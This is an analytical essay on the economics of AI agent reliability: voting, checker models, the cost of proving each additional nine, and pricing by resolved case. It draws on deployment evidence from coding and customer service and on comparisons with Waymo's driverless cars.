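Error budgets are easier to track for web servers than for agents, because a failed web request usually produces an error message, whereas a wrong refund looks like a right one until somebody checks it. All failures also count equally against the budget, though Google recognizes that some are worse than others. It would consider shutting down a contacts service that showed one user's private contacts to another, but not one that failed to load some profile pictures.

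### Votes and retries

Suppose three agents each have a 90 percent chance of getting a task right, independently of one another, and the firm takes the majority answer. The chance that at least two are right is

$$0.9^3 + 3(0.9^2)(0.1) = 0.972$$

so failures fall from 1,000 to 280 per 10,000 tasks, at three times the running cost. Five agents reach 99.1 percent, nine reach 99.9 percent and thirteen reach 99.99 percent. Each nine after the second takes four more agents, which fits Karpathy's rule.

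It is cheaper to keep running the agent until one answer leads by k votes. If there are only two possible answers and each run is right with probability p, the winning answer is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

When p is 90 percent, leads of 2, 3 and 4 votes give success rates of 98.8, 99.86 and 99.98 percent. These leads take an average of 2.4, 3.7 and 5.0 runs, so each additional nine takes about 1.3 more runs.

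Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. Their 20-disk version takes at least 1,048,575 moves to solve. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for one move at a time, and accepted a move once it led every alternative by three votes. The system made every move correctly. If a model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, a lead of three cuts the error rate to about one in a billion.

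The puzzle was unusually well suited to voting because every prompt included a winning strategy and every move had a single right answer. Even so, some errors recurred, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce repeated errors, the researchers discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these often came from faulty reasoning.

Voting doesn't help with tasks the agent always fails, such as the refunds in two currencies. If an agent always fails 5 percent of tasks and fails at random on another 5 percent, a vote of three raises its success rate from 90 to 94.2 percent, and more votes can't raise it above 95 percent. On a task where the agent is right only 30 percent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a vote of three lowers its chance of success to 21.6 percent.

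Retries can also do harm if the first attempt partly worked. If a payment request times out, the money may already have gone through, and a second request could pay the customer twice. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), an agent that retried after errors without checking completed about 58 percent of its tasks. Checking whether the action had already happened raised this to about 80 percent. An agent that checked first and then retried where necessary completed about 72 percent, because each retry was another chance to duplicate an action or hit a new fault.

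### A second model as checker

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, shows how much a check can add when the checker's errors are independent of the agent's. If the checker passes a share β of right answers and a share α of wrong ones, then among the answers it passes

$$\text{odds of being right} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

When checks are independent, each extra nine takes about one more check. Suppose a checker passes 95 percent of right answers and 9.5 percent of wrong ones, and the agent redoes whatever it rejects. Each check then multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by 10. An agent that starts at 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, reaches 98.9 percent after one check, 99.89 percent after two and 99.989 percent after three.

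Checks can be cheap or expensive. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a vendor's own estimate that the small specialist models in its agent cost 2 to 10 percent as much per call as a leading model. In *A3D* (2026), which describes agents that design computer hardware, the version with checking loops cost $7.58 per success, compared with $5.43 for the cheapest version. The checking could still be worth the extra money, because cost per success leaves out the damage from undetected failures.

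#### Shared blind spots

An AI checker often misses the same errors as the agent it checks, because the two may come from the same model family or have learned from similar data. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites tests of 14 open models in which self-checks missed an average of 64.5 percent of a model's own errors, although the models caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. Such a check removes 355 of every 1,000 errors, which adds only 0.19 of a nine.

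Shared blind spots also limit what further checks can do. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 tasks, and each checker catches 90 percent of the errors it can detect. With no blind spots, two checkers reduce the 1,000 errors to 100 and then 10. If no checker can detect 300 of the errors, the same two checks leave 370 and then 307. Even a hundred checkers would leave 300, so the system's reliability can never exceed 97 percent.

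Less extreme cases have no fixed ceiling, but each extra nine takes more checks than the last. Suppose some errors are easy to spot and others hard, so that the chance of a checker missing an error is spread evenly between 0 and 1. After k checks, a share 1/(k + 1) of the errors survives. One extra nine then takes 9 checks, two take 99 and three take 999. The cost per nine is therefore constant only if errors are independent, and can otherwise rise tenfold with each nine.

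Models from different companies share errors too. If models erred at random, two that both missed a question with three wrong options would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time. They actually did so about 60 percent of the time, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). The 2025 paper also found that more accurate models had more similar errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of roughly 12,000 questions, so a vote among them could not have been more than about 98.7 percent accurate.

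Some newer evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as checkers of agents' work. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks, so each model could catch many of the others' mistakes.

A larger or different checker doesn't always help. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tested agents whose actions had to pass both fixed rules and an AI checker. Replacing the original checker, Gemma-4-31B, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not reduce severe errors, which rose by an estimated 2.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −4.3 to 8.4). Severe errors fell by 2.1 points for the agent that had been checking its own work, but that could easily have been chance.

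### Fixed code, narrower work and better models

Ordinary code doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as a language model, and it can check some things perfectly. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that checks an agent's commands before they run. It caught 95.8 percent of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10 percent of valid ones. If 90 percent of an agent's commands were valid, about 99.5 percent of those that passed the check would be valid, though a valid command can still delete the wrong file.

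A developer writing on O'Reilly Radar used several of these methods in a simulation where an AI model plays blackjack by strategies written in plain English. A series of changes raised the share of hands that passed from 31 to 94 percent. The largest jump, from 48 to 79 percent, came from replacing an AI checker with a lookup table. The AI checker had wrongly rejected more than 150 hands, so much of the improvement came from more accurate grading rather than better play.

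Later, switching to a different model raised the pass rate from 84 to 94 percent. This gain was smaller than the lookup table's in percentage points but slightly larger in nines (0.43 compared with 0.39), because it cut failures from 16 to 6 percent. The project stopped just past its first nine, so we can't tell from it whether the second would have cost the same.

A firm can also gain nines by giving the agent less to do. In the earlier customer-service example, sending every dispute to a clerk raises the agent's success rate from 98.9 to 99.9 percent without any engineering, but the firm has to pay for the clerk's time.

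Checks can be selective in the same way. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separates steps that change something, such as canceling a booking, from steps that only look something up. Changes made up 14 to 18 percent of all steps but accounted for most of the risk. In airline tests of Claude Sonnet 4, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96 percent, compared with 19 percent for a lookup. *SABER* has the agent remind itself of the rules and ask the customer to confirm before each change, and it also cleans up the agent's working notes. Together, these measures raised one model's success rate on the airline tasks by a relative 28 percent.

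The simplest option is to wait for a better model. The AI company spreads the cost of developing it over all its customers. If time horizons keep growing at their recent pace, each further nine takes about a year.

### Whether agents get too expensive on long tasks

One economic argument holds that agents can't compete with people on long tasks, however cheap computing becomes. A person's pay rises in proportion to the length of the job. An agent's cost per attempt does too, but longer jobs also take more attempts. In Ord's constant-hazard model, an agent with a 50 percent time horizon of T₅₀ needs an average of 2^(t/T₅₀) attempts to complete a job of length t. If each attempt costs a to run and v to review, per hour of human work, then

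$$\text{cost per success} = (a+v)\,t\cdot 2^{\,t/T_{50}}$$

Suppose an agent costs $20 to run and $15 to review for each hour of a job, a person costs $150 an hour, and the agent's horizon is 16 hours. An 8-hour job costs about $400 with the agent and $1,200 with the person. An 80-hour job costs $89,600 with the agent and $12,000 with the person. The agent is cheaper only on jobs shorter than about 34 hours. If running the agent were free, that limit would rise to 53 hours. Doubling the horizon instead would raise it to 67 hours.

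The result depends mostly on the assumption that the agent starts over after every failure. If the firm instead checks the work every 8 hours and redoes only the part that failed, the 80-hour job costs about $3,960. Cost then rises in proportion to the job's length, as it does for a person. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the best spacing between checks, which balances the cost of checking against the cost of redoing failed work. In their tests on GPT-6 Astra, the spacing they forecast to be cheapest was the cheapest at every checking cost they tried.

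The test used a program to check each part, but many jobs have no such program. If the checker misses 5 percent of bad parts, only about 81 percent of finished 80-hour jobs will be entirely correct. A person also can't always tell after one day whether a two-week project is on track.

The argument's other assumptions are also weak. If κ is 0.7 in the Weibull model, so that the hazard falls as the job goes on, the 80-hour job costs about $23,800 without intermediate checks. Retries aren't independent, because agents fail some tasks no matter how many times they try. People's costs may rise faster than the length of the job, since METR's professionals succeeded less often on longer tasks too.

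### Proving a nine

Even if each nine costs the same to build, proving it costs ten times as much as proving the one before. Suppose a firm tests an agent on n representative tasks and sees no failures. An agent with reliability p would manage this with probability pⁿ. To rule out any lower reliability with 95 percent confidence, the firm needs pⁿ to be at most 0.05, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p} \approx \frac{3}{1-p}$$

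| Reliability to prove | Runs without a failure | Time at 200 tasks a day | Cost at $10 per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 1.5 days | $2,990 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 15 days | $29,950 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 150 days | $299,560 |

An agent that is exactly 99 percent reliable has a 5 percent chance of passing the 299-run test. One that is 99.9 percent reliable passes 74 percent of the time, so a firm that wants to prove two nines this way needs an agent with nearly three nines. Allowing one failure makes the test easier to pass but raises the number of runs required to 473.

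Proving a nine can cost more than the nine is worth. On the $20 task where a failure costs $50, the third nine adds 63 cents per task, so proving it pays for itself after about 47,500 tasks, or eight months at 200 a day. The fourth nine adds only about 6 cents per task, and proving it would take 65 years to pay for itself. That is a hundred times as long, because the proof costs ten times as much and the gain is a tenth as large. Where a failure costs $1,000, proving the third nine pays for itself in just over two weeks.

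Public benchmarks are too small to prove high reliability. A perfect score on the 26 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used would show only that an agent succeeds on at least 89 percent of such tasks. A perfect score on GAIA's 165 questions would raise that minimum to 98.2 percent. Running each task 100 times would reveal more about consistency, but the test would still cover only 26 or 165 different tasks.

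#### Very high reliability

Testing alone is not a feasible way to prove the reliability that aviation requires. To show that a system has no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure. That would take 1,000 copies of the system running nonstop for about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. They also rejected running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because that calculation is valid only if the programs fail independently, and proving independence at this level would itself take an impossible amount of testing.

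A clean record proves little on its own. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that if a system has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show a death rate no higher than that of American drivers.

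### Faulty tests and changing models

These calculations assume that the test marks every answer correctly. Cuadron and colleagues audited τ-bench and found contradictory booking policies and other flaws that limited scores on its airline tasks to about 70 percent. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 tasks because of that audit.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separately found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and that stronger agents failed more often, then read the agents' logs. Nine tasks contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those 25 tasks, the average chance of succeeding five times in a row rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent across 13 agents.

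Faults in a test can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. The first version of the blackjack simulation showed a pass rate of 57 percent, when the true rate was 31 percent, because its AI checker approved almost everything. To prove three nines, a firm needs about 3,000 tasks with almost no mistakes in their instructions or answers, and one faulty task can spoil the result.

Evidence about an agent also goes out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that it may no longer hold once the agent's model, instructions, tools or the documents it searches have changed, and that the firm must then retest the affected parts. If the AI company replaces the model every three months, a firm with 200 tasks a day sees about 18,000 tasks per version, which is enough to prove three nines but not four. A firm with 2,000 tasks a day could prove four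 nines in 15 days.

If people already review a deployed agent's work, the firm can gather much of this evidence at little extra cost by recording what they find. Any failure they miss will make the agent look more reliable than it is.

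## Where firms have deployed agents and what they earn

The break-even and checking models predict that firms will run agents unattended where failures cost little or automatic tests can catch them, and will keep a person making the decisions where an uncaught failure would be expensive.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the largest academic study of working agents, drew on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or pilot use. In 68 percent of these systems, the agent took at most 10 steps before a person stepped in, and in 47 percent it took fewer than five. About half of the systems mainly served the company's own employees. The teams said they started with employees because mistakes did less harm and someone was on hand to notice them.

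The researchers recruited many participants through their own professional networks and finished collecting data in November 2025. Firms may have loosened these limits since then as models improved.

### Coding agents

Coding is the main case where a machine can do much of the checking. A program either compiles or doesn't, tests run in minutes, and a developer can usually restore the previous version if something goes wrong. Pan and colleagues describe this as rare. Mistakes by an AI agent that handles insurance, by contrast, may come to light only when a patient's approval is delayed or the company loses money. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent plan its own work freely, and it kept the agent in an isolated environment and ran automated tests on everything the agent produced.

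In the earlier five-step example, with 90 percent reliability per step and one human check at the end, each task cost $10.16. If the firm replaces the human check with automated tests that cost 10 cents and catch every failure, the cost falls to $1.86. If the tests miss a tenth of the failures, about 6.5 percent of the accepted work is faulty. At $100 per uncaught failure, the cost per task is then $8.23, still less than with the human check. At $1,000 per uncaught failure, it is about $67, and the firm should keep the human reviewer.

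Firms seem to divide their code this way. In August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 140 of its readers and panel members (Plumb 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Among those whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, 32 percent already let some low-risk agents or changes go into production on automated checks alone, 24 percent were building systems to allow this within a year, and 42 percent expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future.

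The share allowing or planning unreviewed changes fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August, while the share keeping human review rose from 20 to 42 percent. This may be partly because more respondents had the final say on AI purchases in August (53 percent) than in July (44 percent). But the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes also fell among respondents with the final say, from 88 to 61 percent.

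A real change of that size in one month would be surprising. The two surveys covered different, self-selected people, and the August figure comes from only about 118 respondents. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools also jumped from 31 to 59 percent in the same month, which suggests that the two groups differed in more than their opinions. The August split is probably more informative than the drop.

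Of the organizations VentureBeat surveyed that test their agents before release, 61 percent said that at least once in the previous 12 months, an agent or AI feature had passed those tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. That is a reason for caution about automated checks, but it doesn't show what share of releases fail. If each release that passes has a 1 percent chance of causing such a failure, a firm with 94 releases a year has a 61 percent chance of at least one.

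There is less evidence on what coding agents earn for the firms that use them. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. At companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 31 percent of respondents said their organizations were scaling coding agents. Across all companies, 32 percent said they had decided against buying at least one piece of software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. About a third of organizations that use AI in software engineering reported lower costs there. These are respondents' own judgments, and the survey doesn't show how often the agents' code was right.

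### Customer service

AI customer-service agents often reply without human review, and their sellers publish success rates. Fin, the company formerly called Intercom, sells an agent also named Fin. The company's *AI Customer Service Agent Pricing Comparison* reports an average resolution rate of 76 percent across more than 8,000 customers, well short of one nine (90 percent). The same page gives rates for three individual customers, of 49, 65 and 72 percent.

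A 76 percent resolution rate can be profitable because the agent passes most of the other cases to a person, and many of its mistakes cost little. Fin's *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation* puts the average cost of a human-handled contact at $6, compared with $0.99 for each case its agent resolves. At those prices, a firm with 10,000 conversations would pay $60,000 for people to handle them all. If the agent resolved 76 percent, the firm would pay about $7,500 to Fin and $14,400 for people to handle the rest, saving about $38,000. The remaining cases are probably harder than average, which would make the saving smaller.

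Some cases that look resolved will have been answered wrongly. Each resolution saves the firm $5.01, so if 5 percent are wrong, the agent still saves money as long as a wrong answer costs less than about $100. Handling a repeat message from a customer costs far less than that. But some wrong answers are more expensive. Pal and Bhattacharya note that Air Canada was held liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares.

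Sellers earn substantial amounts from this market. Fin says its agent resolves more than a million conversations a week, which would bring in about $50 million a year at the list price. Salesforce agreed in June 2026 to buy the company for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). By then, Salesforce's own agent platform, Agentforce, had reached $1.2 billion in annual recurring revenue, triple the figure a year earlier, though firms also use it for other kinds of work.

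### Paying per resolved case

Some sellers charge only when their agent succeeds, and others charge for every attempt. The table leaves out subscription fees and free allowances. The Zendesk prices are estimates published by Intercom, a competitor, because Zendesk doesn't publish its own.

| Product | Price | Unit | Cost per 1,000 conversations, 60% resolved | Cost per 1,000 conversations, 90% resolved |
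|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Resolved conversation | $594 | $891 |
| Zendesk | $1.20–$1.50 | Verified resolution | $720–$900 | $1,080–$1,350 |
| Agentforce | $2.00 | Any conversation | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Agentforce customers can instead pay about 10 cents for each action the agent takes, again whether or not it solves the problem.

Charging per resolution moves some of the risk from the buyer to the seller. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom executives explain that they earn less if the agent underperforms, and that the whole company now concentrates on raising resolution rates. Buyers, however, can't easily predict their bills. Intercom also promises Fin's largest customers, those with at least 250,000 conversations a month, a 65 percent resolution rate or a payment of $1 million. At the list price and the guaranteed rate,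 the smallest of these customers would pay about that much in fees over six months.

The seller's incentive to improve reliability is strong at today's success rates but shrinks with each nine. Raising Fin's success rate from 76 to 90 percent on 10,000 conversations would earn it another $1,386. The second nine (99 percent) would add $891, and the third (99.9 percent) only $89. The third nine could be worth much more to the buyer. If each failure costs the buyer $50 on top of a $6 human contact, preventing 90 failures saves about $5,000, and the seller receives less than 2 percent of that. A seller could still profit from the third nine by charging a higher price or winning customers from less reliable rivals, but only if buyers can tell that its agent is more reliable.

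#### Who decides what counts as resolved

The sellers define what counts as a resolved case. Fin counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. After 24 hours of silence, Fin assumes that the case is resolved and charges for it. A customer who gives up in frustration can therefore count as a success, unless the agent detects the frustration and hands the case to a person. Fin cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation. It also charges for a handoff to a person when the buyer has set up a procedure that ends in one, but it excludes these handoffs from the resolution rate.

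Zendesk introduced a stricter test in May 2026. If the customer hasn't followed up after 72 hours, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent met the request. Zendesk charges only for the cases that pass. Because the model has only the text, it could approve a polite and confident answer that was wrong.

Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, 300 customers confirm that the agent helped, 460 leave silently and 240 ask for a person. Fin's definition gives a resolution rate of 76 percent. If a fifth of the silent customers received a wrong answer or gave up, the true rate is about 67 percent. The seller has little financial reason to find those 92 failures, because it has already charged for them.

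A published resolution rate can also change without any change in the agent. In *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, Zendesk warns customers that their automated resolution rate may rise because it now includes cases that did not pass the language model's check, as long as the customer didn't ask for more help. Zendesk doesn't bill for those cases, so the rate on a manager's dashboard can be higher than the rate the firm pays for.

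Pricing can even give the seller a reason to favor one answer over another. When Intercom's Fin agent screens potential buyers for a customer's sales team, Intercom lists a price of $9.99 for each one the agent accepts and $0.99 for each one it rejects. The customer sets the criteria, but Intercom earns about ten times as much from an acceptance. Firms that buy on these terms would do well to check a random sample of results themselves.

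### Finance, health and infrastructure

In these fields, a person usually makes the consequential decision, as at DBS Bank and Duke Energy. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. A second model scores its confidence in each answer. Experts review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest, so the team can also catch errors the second model misses. Another team's agent investigates faults in computer systems and writes bug reports for engineers, but it can't change the systems.

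Published accounts of agent deployments tend to report time or money saved rather than success rates. Lorica reports that an agent at Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment, cut a 20-minute diagnosis to about 20 seconds in an internal test, but warns that most such figures come from vendors or the companies themselves.

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up roughly 70 to 75 percent of the variable costs of an AI customer-service agent in banking, and running the model 20 to 25 percent. McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20 percent of the runs when agents open new accounts.

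If both sets of figures applied to the same process, one expert review would cost about 20 times as much as running the model once. Halving the number of reviews would cut variable costs by about 36 percent, compared with only about 11 percent from halving the price of the model. A more reliable agent could therefore save a bank the most money on expert reviews, provided the bank trusted it enough to review fewer cases.

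McKinsey estimates that agents could cut the full cost of opening an account from $50–$150 to $10–$30. Its illustrative example uses five to seven agents and still includes two to four teams of people to oversee them.

*READY or Not* (2026) evaluates agents and their human reviewers as a single system to identify the cheapest way to reach a required reliability. Agents with similar success rates without review needed different amounts of review to reach the same target, like the two refund agents in the earlier example.

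### Firms that changed course

McDonald's tested an IBM system that took spoken orders at its drive-throughs, but ended the pilot after mixed results and repeated ordering errors, according to Pal and Bhattacharya. This appears at first to conflict with the idea that firms can leave low-stakes work to agents, since a wrong order does little harm.

One explanation, based on the break-even formula, is that automating an order saves so little labor that even a small cost of failure matters. Suppose an automated order saves $1 of a worker's time and costs 20 cents, while correcting a wrong order costs $5. The system then needs to get about 87 percent of orders completely right to break even. If a typical order has five items and the system records each one correctly 97 percent of the time, only 86 percent of orders will be completely right.

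Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced a customer-service agent in 2024, laid off workers and paused hiring. It partly reversed this in 2025, when it began recruiting people again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given cost too much weight and ended up with "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025).

The agent still handled two-thirds of customer inquiries after the change, however, according to Customer Experience Dive. Later in 2025, Siemiatkowski told investors that it was doing the work of 853 full-time employees, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved the company $60 million, the same outlet reported. Klarna also said that repeat issues had fallen by 25 percent since the agent's launch. That is better evidence of quality than short conversations, because customers who get a wrong answer often have to come back. Klarna appears to have given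 the agent too many cases at first and then returned some to people.

Ford had a similar experience with AI tools for quality control, where a missed defect can lead to a recall. In June 2026 it said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because the tools had performed worse than expected (Bussewitz 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*). Ford still credits AI with part of its recent improvement in quality. The week of that announcement, it ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality for the first time in 16 years (Illingworth 2026, *The Work AI Handed Back*).

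Nobody knows how common such reversals are. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies, about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. That figure combines rehiring with regret, which are quite different outcomes, and a company that rehires 10 of 500 people counts the same as one that rehires them all.

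### Whether profits have followed

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 percent of respondents attributed at least some of their organization's earnings before interest and taxes to its use of AI. The figure was 39 percent a year earlier (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), and a difference that small could easily be chance. Over the same year, the share of large companies scaling agents rose from 27 to 40 percent.

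The question covers all uses of AI, including chatbots, and relies on what respondents believe about their company's finances. It also measures how many firms gained, not how much, so a company whose gain grew from 1 to 4 percent of earnings would not change the result. But the share reporting both a gain of at least 5 percent and significant value from AI was also flat, at about 6 percent.

Individual workers report much more benefit, with 80 percent of respondents saying that AI had made them more productive. A firm doesn't automatically earn more when its employees save time, since it still pays their salaries and may have no extra work to give them. Only 14 percent of respondents at organizations using AI said that it had reduced their total workforce over the past year, although 32 percent had predicted this in the previous survey.

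### Whether reliability or organization is the obstacle

Tinkoff and colleagues argue that the limit is increasingly an organization's "ability to absorb change". Among the 92 respondents whose companies gained most from AI, nearly three-quarters said they had fundamentally redesigned how work is done, compared with a quarter of the others. This correlation doesn't show that redesigning work caused the gains, since companies may be more willing to do it once AI has proved useful. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells advice on reorganizing companies.

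Lorica gives examples independent of McKinsey's survey. The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years combining customer records and replacing old systems before it introduced an agent for its fans. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie found that 88 percent of its AI trials had never reached widespread use, and built a shared platform so that each team no longer had to develop its own.

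The people who build agents put more weight on reliability. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 38 percent ranked core technical performance as their top priority, compared with 17 percent for compliance and 3 percent for governance. Core technical performance also includes the ability to handle more users, so the 38 percent figure somewhat overstates concern about reliability. The balance was more even in the interviews, where older computer systems and their security rules limited what the agent could do in five of the 20 cases, and errors that grew with task complexity were a problem in five, with some overlap. Seven teams lacked adequate tests and had to rely on experts while they built their own.

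Each survey's results may partly reflect who answered it. Engineers see the agent's errors every day, while the executives who made up much of McKinsey's sample see projects stall between departments.

The two explanations also overlap, because bad data makes an agent less reliable. Suppose an agent answers 95 percent of questions correctly when it can find the customer's record and 40 percent when it can't. If 30 percent of records are missing, its success rate is 78.5 percent. Reducing the missing share to 5 percent would raise the success rate to about 92 percent, a gain of 0.44 of a nine with the same model. The firm would record the money it spent on this improvement in reliability as spending on data.

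The share of firms reporting a profit effect stayed flat during the year, even though models improved a great deal. This could be because organization is the main obstacle, but the checking model predicts something similar. In that model, the larger savings come only when a firm can safely stop checking, and many firms' agents could be much better than a year ago and still not be reliable enough for that.

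The organizational explanation fits the reversals less well. Klarna and Ford had already deployed their systems and reorganized staff around them, then changed course because the quality was too low. But a better model doesn't always help a firm that has built its process around an old one. One team in the interviews kept running older models because newer ones broke its agent's workflow.

A firm could separate the two causes by changing one at a time. It could give some teams a better model with the same data and procedures, and give others cleaner data with the same model. It could then compare how many errors reach customers and how much review each team still needs. If the better model reduces errors but not the amount of review, the obstacle is probably the firm's own rules or habits.

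## What driverless cars, airliners and mammography show

Firms have run AI agents for only a few years, too short a time to show who pays for the last nines of reliability. Driverless cars, airliners and breast-cancer screening have longer records. In all three, automation took over work that people had done, and somebody had to decide how many of those people were still needed.

### Waymo and the human standard

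Human drivers are hard to match. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, estimates that people driving in its service areas have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles, which is 5.4 nines of reliability per mile. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured about one crash every 330 miles for Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system. That is roughly 1,000 times the crash rate of the average human driver, a gap of three nines.

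Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

Other researchers have also found large reductions. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims.

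| Source | Waymo's driverless miles | What it counts | Change from human drivers | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | −95% | 1.3 |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any injury | −82% | 0.7 |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Any injury | −81% | 0.7 |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes people would report to police | −68% | 0.5 |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | −92% | 1.1 |
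| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | −88% | 0.9 |

Waymo is therefore about one nine better than the people it replaced, on top of the five or so that human drivers already had.

#### How solid the comparison is

Companies must report even minor crashes of driverless cars, but human drivers report only about half of their crashes. To make the two comparable, the IIHS researchers discarded duplicates and incidents in which the automation was off, then judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of the remaining crashes to the police. Waymo instead raises its estimate of the injury rate for human drivers to allow for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, its 82 percent reduction would be about 74 percent.

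Results also vary by city. IIHS found 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where it had little data.

Part of the reduction in injuries comes from driverless cars often being empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 percent of driverless cars in crashes had no passenger. Among the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28 percent of those involving driverless cars and 66 percent of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure was 44 percent when the car had a passenger, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap.

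Waymo's crash rate per mile is also lower because it includes miles driven without a rider. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. If that share applied everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, which is still about a third of the human rate.

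Both of Waymo's figures in the table exclude freeway driving. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, 271 million miles is still too few to support a firm conclusion about death rates.

#### What removing the driver earned

Waymo operates in 15 US cities and completed 15 million rides in 2025 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The Miami Herald reported that by May 2026 Waymo was providing 500,000 trips a week and aiming for a million by the end of the year. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's accounts, but the division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February, so they evidently expect the profit to come later.

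Driverless cars still need some human labor. Hubbard counts 161,824 times in that quarter when Waymo's remote staff in California helped a stopped car, or about 4 per 100 rides. That is one every 206 miles, or roughly 7,000 for every injury crash. In the terms used for agents, Waymo's cars rarely fail but often escalate to a human.

Escalating to a person still costs much less than employing a driver. If each request takes five minutes of a person's time and the cars average 15 miles per hour, one hour of remote help covers about 165 hours of driving. Waymo could not have achieved that ratio if its cars could not detect when they were stuck, however good their average record.

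#### Who pays for the next nine

Riders can hardly notice the difference in safety between Waymo and human drivers. Someone who travels 5,000 miles a year would be in an injury crash about once in 53 years with human drivers and once in 300 years with Waymo. Crashes are too rare at either rate to affect many people's choice of taxi.

Liability gives Waymo a stronger reason to improve, because it owns the cars. Suppose each injury crash costs it $100,000, whoever is at fault. Cutting crashes from the human rate to Waymo's present rate then saves $1.32 on an average California ride of 4.25 miles, and adding a full nine would save only another 26 cents.

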